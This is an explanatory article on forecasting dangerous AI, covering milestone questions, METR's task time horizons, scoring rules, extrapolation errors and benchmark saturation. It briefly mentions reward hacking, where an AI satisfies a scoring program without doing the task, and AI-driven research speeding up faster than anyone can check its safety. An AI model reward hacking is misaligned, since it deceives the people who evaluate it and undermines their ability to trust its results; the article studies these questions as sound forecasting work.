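# Milestone Questions and Trend Metrics in Forecasting Dangerous AI

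## What are milestone questions and trend metrics?

Milestone questions and trend metrics are two ways of forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will become dangerous. A milestone question is about whether or when a defined event will happen, such as an AI winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad. A trend metric is a quantity, such as a test score, that researchers measure repeatedly and extrapolate to predict its future values. Forecasters often apply both to the same danger, and the resulting dates do not always match.

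A company with AI that can automate AI research could use it to build a better system, and use that to build a better one still, possibly faster than anyone could check whether the results were safe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has a milestone for this danger called the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that the milestone would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

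A measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, influenced them most. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had given METR extensive internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

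Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated several related numbers. One was uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's or a company's work. Another combined uplift with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds statistically from many benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems.)

| Quantity extrapolated | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
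|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about a year. A fuller model, which also counted the speedup from automation itself, gave a median of February 2027 when the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate for November. These differences come from the choice of metric, the assumed shape of the curve and the value at which the milestone counts as reached, not from disagreement about what the milestone is.

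### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Besides automated research, the usual list of dangerous capabilities includes cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and autonomous action, in which a system pursues long tasks in the world without human direction. None of them requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND. This is why several leading companies tie their safeguards to specific capabilities.

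The same report distinguishes between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The earliest moment matters most for safety, because a system can do harm before it goes on sale.

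Metrics cover some items on the list better than others. One widely used metric is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR calculates it from AI systems' success rates on tasks that take human experts different amounts of time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, those tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A rising horizon is therefore fairly direct evidence about automated research and cyberattacks, but much weaker evidence about biology. METR (2026) adds that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

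### The forms of a forecast and how to score it

The simplest forecast of a milestone is a single probability. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. A fuller forecast is a distribution over dates, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. People tend to quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. But two forecasters with the same median of 2032 may put the chance of the event happening next year at 2% and 20%, and that difference will matter more than the median to anyone who has to prepare for the danger.

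For a trend metric, the forecaster fixes the date and predicts the value. A set of quantiles is the natural way to state the forecast. If the 90% quantile of a score for the end of 2027 is 70, the forecaster gives the score a 90% chance of being 70 or lower on that date. Many published extrapolations give only a central value. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, extends a trend of 0.55 units a year to a score of about 4.4 by October 2028.

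Before anyone can score one of these forecasts, someone must resolve the question by deciding what the answer turned out to be, under criteria that the question's author wrote in advance. Resolving a question about a benchmark score usually means looking the score up, but resolving one about the Superhuman AI Researcher means judging what a company would prefer in a choice that it will probably never face. Even thresholds that companies write for themselves can be disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

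The usual score for yes/no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%, and the outcomes are yes, no and yes. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and their average is 0.31. Someone who answered 50% every time would have done better, with a score of 0.25, because the forecaster's one confident mistake outweighed the two good forecasts.

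The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. To score a distribution over dates the same way, one can split it into yes/no questions about whether the event will have happened by the end of each year.

Quantiles need a different scoring rule, and a common one is the pinball loss. Suppose a forecaster's 90% quantile for a time horizon is 100 hours. The penalty is 0.1 × 40 = 4 if the horizon turns out to be 60 hours, and 0.9 × 40 = 36 if it turns out to be 140 hours. Both outcomes miss by 40 hours, but the second penalty is nine times as large because the forecaster had called an outcome above 100 hours unlikely.

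### How a trend becomes a date

A milestone can be a point on a trend. Let *m*(*t*) be the highest value that any AI system has reached on a metric by time *t*, and let *c* be the threshold, the value at which people treat a system as dangerous. The date of the milestone is then the first time at which the metric reaches the threshold:

*T*(*c*) = the earliest *t* at which *m*(*t*) ≥ *c*

In mathematics, a first-passage time is the time a quantity takes to first reach a given threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this concept to place AGI at a lower threshold and superintelligence at a higher one on the same capability curve. In the paper's reference case, where AI does not speed up its own development, the curve takes four times as long to reach the higher threshold as the lower one.

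If the metric grows exponentially from its current value *m*₀, doubling every *d* months, it will reach the threshold *c* after *d* × log₂(*c*/*m*₀) months. For example, a metric that is now at 1 and doubles every six months will reach 16 after four doublings, or two years. Raising the threshold to 64 would delay the date by one year.

The conversion also works in the other direction, from milestone dates to metric values. Because *m*(*t*) records the best result so far, it cannot fall, so "the metric reaches *c* by date *t*" and "the metric is at least *c* on date *t*" describe the same event and have the same probability. If someone sees a 30% chance that the time horizon will reach 1,000 hours by the end of 2027, then 1,000 hours is the 70% quantile of their forecast for that day. One milestone gives only one such quantile per date, so recovering the whole forecast of the metric takes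 date distributions for many thresholds.

All of this assumes that people agree on *m* and *c*, but usually they do not, and the threshold is a judgment. The AI Futures Project's earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the 80% time horizon required for this milestone from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, that change alone brings the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or about seven months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift.

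The metric can also change. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated its models, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to the 131 days used above (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Costa (2026) points out more generally, in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, that a score depends on the version of the benchmark, the prompting, the computing budget and the judge as well as on the AI. A dated forecast therefore needs a defined target, a variable that tracks progress and a rule for the threshold. Costa tried to build such a forecast from public records but gave up, partly because only seven of the 62 systems in the sample had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

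Some milestones specify both a metric and a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's current safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra concludes from METR's estimate that Anthropic seems to have crossed this threshold already. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a much higher industry-wide threshold, which is met when AI makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. METR's entire range, 1.3 to 3, is below that threshold.

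### The case for each

Expert surveys and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus mainly use milestone questions. Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. METR and Epoch AI are the main producers of trend metrics.

Milestones are events that people care about directly. A health ministry preparing for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals wants to know when such attacks will become feasible, and to estimate that from a benchmark score, it must also guess how scores relate to real attacks. METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are tidier than most real work, they cover few fields, and the human times come from people with little background knowledge of the task. The definition of a milestone such as Superhuman AI Researcher will also mean the same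 after every current benchmark has gone out of use, and forecasters can use any evidence to predict it, including evidence that nobody has quantified.

But the answers are sensitive to wording. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and, separately, when all labor would be automated. Sarma and colleagues report that the medians were 2047 and 2116. The two events sound nearly alike, so the 69-year gap probably doesn't reflect a considered view of how they differ. The respondents also can't learn from their errors soon, because a forecast about 2047 may not be tested for decades.

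The main advantage of trend metrics is frequent feedback. METR added new models to its time-horizon page fifteen times between March 2025 and May 2026, and each addition was a small test for anyone who had extrapolated the curve. Forecasters can also fit a trend to past values and check how well their method would have worked at an earlier date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for September 2024 and finds that an extrapolation made then would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. However, these tests are not fully independent, since 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit came from METR's time-horizon program, and a flaw in its tasks would affect most of the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder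 to measure.

The deeper dispute is whether a metric's value carries over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio for OpenAI stayed at 33, forecasters could still use the trend by correcting for a fixed delay. Each threshold would be crossed about five doublings late, or some 22 months at 131 days per doubling. A fixed correction would fail if the ratio kept growing, and Naam finds that it is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is thin evidence for a lasting divergence,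 but it matters because every conversion of a trend into a date assumes a steady relation between the metric and real work.

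## How is a task time horizon measured and extrapolated?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's method for measuring time horizons. The scale is meant to cover many years of progress. A score of 60% on an easy benchmark from 2019 is hard to compare with the same score on a hard one from 2025, but an hour of human work is the same unit in both years.

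### Tasks and human working times

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three sources. They wrote the 66 shortest, which take people 1 to 30 seconds, because they needed very easy tasks to measure early systems such as GPT-2. In one, the AI must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software, cybersecurity, machine learning and reasoning problems that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. A nine-minute example is fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The last seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. Software scores every answer, so each task needs a success criterion that a computer can check.

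METR measured how long the tasks take by timing professionals with about five years' experience. Those who attempted the HCAST tasks worked in the same computer environment as the AIs and earned bonuses for finishing and for being fast. The study drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

A task's human time is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean keeps one very slow worker from dominating the estimate. Thomas Kwa, the study's first author, wrote in a later note for METR that ordinary averages would have made the times about 25% longer.

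The human time counts only successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Where METR has no usable timing, it relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR used estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later suite. Long tasks rely on estimates most often. In the January 2026 version, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

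Human time also doesn't capture how much expertise a task requires. Few people can solve a simple differential equation, but those who can may do it as quickly as other people multiply two two-digit numbers. The host raised this example in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Rein, a co-author of the original study, replied that METR wanted to factor expertise out. AIs could already answer olympiad questions that very few people can, yet they often failed at mundane jobs only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein's intuition was that length is closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he said this idea was hard to define precisely.

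### From repeated runs to a horizon

Each AI attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's later practice. It works inside a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR records each run as a success or a failure, so partial progress counts as failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an AI satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

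METR then fits a curve for each AI that relates its success to human time. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation, the curve is

logit(*p*) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time of a task in minutes and *p* is the probability that the AI completes it. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It equals *a* for a one-minute task and falls by *b* each time *t* doubles. The fitting procedure finds the *a* and *b* that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

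At 50% success the odds are even and the logit is zero. Setting *a* − *b* log₂(*t*) to zero gives log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*, so

50% horizon = 2^(*a*/*b*)

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is ln 4, or about 1.386. Solving for *t* again gives

80% horizon = 2^((*a* − 1.386)/*b*)

Suppose *a* is 4.13 and *b* is 0.70. Then *a*/*b* is 5.9, and the 50% horizon is 2^5.9, or about 60 minutes. For the 80% horizon, (4.13 − 1.386)/0.70 is 3.92, and 2^3.92 is about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues reported almost the same horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest system in their study, with 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%.

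The 80% horizon is not independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same two numbers. AIs occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve, which would otherwise predict almost none. A flatter curve reaches 80% at shorter tasks and 50% at longer ones. Alexander Barry demonstrated this in a March 2026 note for METR by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered performance was strictly better.

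A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can still consistently succeed or fail at individual tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, while METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon estimate depends mostly on how many different tasks have lengths near it.

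### From horizons to a doubling time

In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. For systems released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. The first stage doesn't use release dates, so the per-AI curves don't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticize other parts of the method, call the growth "entirely empirical" and do not challenge it.

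Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The estimate from METR's January 2026 version is 131 days (about 4.3 months), and Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months in November 2026.

Much of the difference between these doubling times comes from the choice of starting year, so they don't necessarily show a steady acceleration. The January version gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues had already found a doubling time of about three months using only systems from 2024, but they thought it too fragile to extrapolate. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the January confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. That interval is entirely below the long-run figure, which is fairly good evidence of acceleration since 2023, but these numbers alone are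 much weaker evidence of a further acceleration during 2026.

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. However, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable trend models to the January data. They fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

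### Extrapolating to a working month

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon in late 2025, at about five hours. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. To reach a one-month horizon from five hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 167/5 = 33.4, which takes log₂(33.4), or about 5.06, doublings. Multiplying this number by the doubling time gives the time needed to reach a one-month horizon.

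| Estimate of the trend | Doubling time | Wait for a 167-hour horizon | Date, counting from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 study, systems since 2019 | 7 months | 35 months | November 2028 |
| January 2026 version, systems since 2023 | 4.3 months | 22 months | October 2027 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 18 months | June 2027 |
| January 2026 version, systems since 2024 | 2.9 months | 15 months | March 2027 |

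The original study projected that AI would reach this threshold between late 2028 and early 2031. The faster rows differ from that range mostly because they use shorter doubling times.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. Starting from the bottom of that interval leaves 5.9 doublings to go, which would take 25 months at 4.3 months per doubling. Starting from the top leaves 3.8 doublings, which would take 16 months.

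A stricter standard of success makes the projected date later. In the original study, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a ratio of about a tenth, partly because of the flattened curves described above. If the 80% horizon starts at a tenth of the 50% horizon, it needs 3.3 more doublings than the 50% horizon to reach a working month, which adds 14 months at the same rate.

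The last part of the calculation also assumes that the trend holds for tasks longer than any METR used to establish it. The longest task in the January suite takes about 30 hours, so nearly half of the 5.06 doublings lie beyond that length. Thomas Kwa adds that AGI might have an infinite horizon, in which case growth would eventually become faster than exponential. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the parameter that governs this can move the arrival of the Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. METR has little data for estimating that parameter.

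### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the extrapolated dates but leaves the doubling time unchanged, as does a constant gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's. An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more serious because it also changes the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, tested both kinds in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which treated the human times as uncertain instead of exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the January rate. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task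 that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that.

Barry's corrections would mostly lower the horizon estimates. He estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise, the lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated on average. Correcting for this could lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although Barry considers the size of the correction very uncertain. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

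One of the problems was a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which until March 2026 included regularization, here a penalty that discouraged steep curves. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, which shifts a single forecast by about six weeks at the January rate. The penalty had lengthened the horizons of strong systems and tended to shorten those of weak ones, so it must also have made the trend look slightly too steep.

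The original study contains a clearer example of an error in the slope. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems for which annotators estimated how long a human would take. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for systems from 2024. This is probably because annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made the weaker systems' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

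METR's suite could have a similar flaw at the long end, where it has few human timings. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the January estimates rise from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. If the long tasks take half as long as METR supposes and the short ones are correct, the true rise is 5.5 doublings, and the doubling time is about 18% longer than it appears. ErnestScribbler identifies another bias of this type, which nobody can test without more data from METR. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and the trend too slow.

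None of these errors is nearly large enough to eliminate the exponential growth in the data. The horizons range from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two or three at one end changes the slope only modestly.

### Do equal multiples mean equal gains?

On a logarithmic chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that they represent the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, *f*, that the data could bend:

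logit(*p*) = *a* − *b* *f*(log₂(*t*))

In this version, *b* and *f* are the same for all AIs, while *a* differs. When Nguyen and Fithian tested it on task families held out from the fitting, it predicted success better than a straight-line version on all 12 of their scoring measures. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. A small improvement is therefore enough to move an AI's time horizon across that range, and the tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes took much less improvement than the next tenfold rise.

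Their analysis also partly supports METR's chart. It estimates each AI's ability, *a*, directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on the suite, even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

This matters for the extrapolation to 167 hours because nobody knows the shape of *f* beyond about 30 hours. AIs could go from a 30-hour horizon to a month-long one with little improvement if difficulty levels off there, but the same step could take years if difficulty rises steeply. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect the roughly straight relationship to continue.

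Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on a benchmark can reflect a tiny gain in capability or a huge one. A comment on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by the user shash42, gives an example. Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 75% of METR's tasks, up from 66% for an earlier system, o3. That modest gain in score corresponds to roughly a tripling of the time horizon.

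The post goes further and suggests that exponential growth follows almost automatically from METR's choice of curve. A METR employee replied with a different curve that also produced an exponential trend. The employee explained that the tasks are spread fairly evenly across the logarithm of the time humans take to complete them, and that scores have risen at a roughly constant rate, so each equal gain in score multiplies the horizon by a constant factor.

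That reply is convincing about the choice of curve, but it doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because a doubled horizon need not mean doubled ability. The objection matters little to someone who only wants to know when AIs will complete month-long tasks, since that forecast is in hours throughout. It matters more when hours are a proxy for something else, such as the automation of AI research.

### Training on similar tasks

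AI companies can improve their systems' scores on METR's tasks without seeing them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. HCAST's documentation gives each task's topic, and most tasks in that range involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A company could buy or generate training material on the same topics, and solving even one or two more of the 14 tasks would lengthen its system's horizon considerably. The author doesn't accuse any company of doing this to look good on METR's chart, and companies have commercial reasons to train on such work anyway.

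With so few tasks, chance features of the task set can also affect the estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours but failed all six tasks of two to four hours. The curve in the example above falls between these results, predicting about 40% success on a 90-minute task and 25% on a three-hour one. It therefore puts the horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded more often than not on somewhat longer tasks. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity, the subject of most of the six tasks.

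Barry checked for one form of the problem, memorized answers, by removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from losing its very high scores on the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The check can't detect training on different tasks of the same kind.

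The second form of the problem, the worry that METR overestimates AIs by testing what companies focus on, is harder to dismiss. In the podcast, Rein called it "basically a legitimate concern". Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's November update included some of these tasks. AIs had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

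The bias matters less for cyberattacks and the programming part of AI research, because targeted training in these areas produces the abilities that people fear. The trend could greatly overstate progress in AI's ability to choose which research to pursue.

### What METR says a horizon does not mean

The hours in METR's time horizon describe how long a human would need for a task, and AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR has published several warnings about the metric, and the most common misreading is that a five-hour horizon means an AI can work alone for five hours. A long task in METR's sense is also one that people can't easily divide among themselves, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals the next fault. An AI that solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems has done a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand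 people could have shared the work.

A five-hour horizon also does not mean that people can safely hand over every shorter task to an AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when errors are costly and hard to spot. METR can't simply publish a 99% horizon instead, because measuring one would take, by Thomas Kwa's estimate, about 300 highly varied tasks at each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect AI would never reach 99%, and its measured horizon would be zero.

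In a follow-up on other kinds of work, METR found similar time horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Even within software, the measured horizon depends heavily on how well the timed workers know the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real repairs to METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AIs' success rates fitted the contractors' times. Horizons based on the staff's times would therefore be 5 to 18 times shorter, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.3 months, an AI would reach a given horizon 10 to 18 months later when measured against staff instead of contractors.

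Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messier work, such as novelty or the need for real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what a task's length would predict. However, AIs improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This suggests that messiness lowers performance but has little effect on the rate of improvement, at least within the narrow range of messiness that these tasks cover. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work, where the gap was growing, suggests that the rate may also differ for real work.

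The very long horizons that forecasters care about are the hardest to interpret. All of METR's tasks at the time of Kwa's note were self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could work on a project for three years with ordinary feedback from a manager, or with no contact at all. Kwa writes that there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involved exchanges with a human. The AI Futures Project's one-year requirement for an Automated Coder has the same ambiguity.

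## What happens to a trend when its benchmark saturates?

A benchmark saturates when the best AI systems score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Scores then level off whether or not the systems are still improving. A forecaster who watches only the scores could mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress, which is a serious fault in a metric meant to warn of danger.

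### Why scores flatten

Most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. A weak system can answer only the easiest ones, so its score stays near the minimum even as it improves. Scores climb quickly once systems can answer questions of typical difficulty, then slow again when only the hardest remain. The result is an S-curve, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

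*C* is the AI's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. An AI whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α* is large when the questions are similar in difficulty, because scores then rise from very low to very high over a narrow range of capability.

The paper sets its scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Two further gains of the same size would raise the score to 98% and then 99%. The three equal gains in capability add about 10, 4 and 1.5 points to the score.

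Measurement errors also matter more near the maximum score. At a score of 50%, a one-point error on WinoGrande shifts the capability estimate by 0.04 units, which is less than a month of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year. At 98%, the same error shifts the estimate by about half a unit, or 11 months.

The highest possible score on a benchmark is often below 100% in practice because some questions are faulty. A well-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a system can't score much above 93% without cheating.

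MMLU appeared in 2020, when the best system, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, an average rise of about 14 points a year. A straight line through those two results would have passed 100% around 2024. But GPT-4o reached only 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 only 90.2% a year later, after which companies stopped reporting the test. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3 hours for GPT-5, progress almost none of which showed up in MMLU scores.

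Humanity's Last Exam, one of MMLU's successors, came out in early 2025 with a best score of 13.4%. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%, close to the steepest part of the S-curve, where a given gain in capability adds the most points. Lee expected saturation to begin within perhaps another year or two.

Extrapolation is also unreliable at the bottom of the curve, because forecasters can't tell how far away the steep part is while every system scores near zero. Only the middle of the curve allows reliable extrapolation, and AI systems now cross it quickly. MMLU remained useful for about four years, and METR's task suite for little more than one.

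### How METR's suite reached its ceiling

A time horizon has no maximum score, so METR's suite saturates differently. Finding the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50% requires some tasks that it usually completes and some longer ones that it usually fails. When the suite has few tasks left that the AI usually fails, the data still rule out very short horizons but barely limit how long the horizon could be.

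Claude Opus 4.6 reached this point in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, then at about 12 after correcting its fitting procedure in March. According to Cotra, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at the January rate of 131 days per doubling. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, spanned about nine months.

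With so few long tasks, each one had a large effect. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours, but the bottom of its interval was below GPT-5.2's estimate. GPT-5.2 had come out only two months earlier, and many people took the doubling as a sign that progress was accelerating. Opus 4.6 was very probably the better system, because both had attempted the same tasks, but the suite could not measure how much better it was.

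Other evidence suggested that the suite was missing real progress. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but Cotra judged them better than a simple reading of the measured horizons would suggest. She doubted that her colleagues at METR could create enough similar but harder tasks to measure true horizons through the end of the year.

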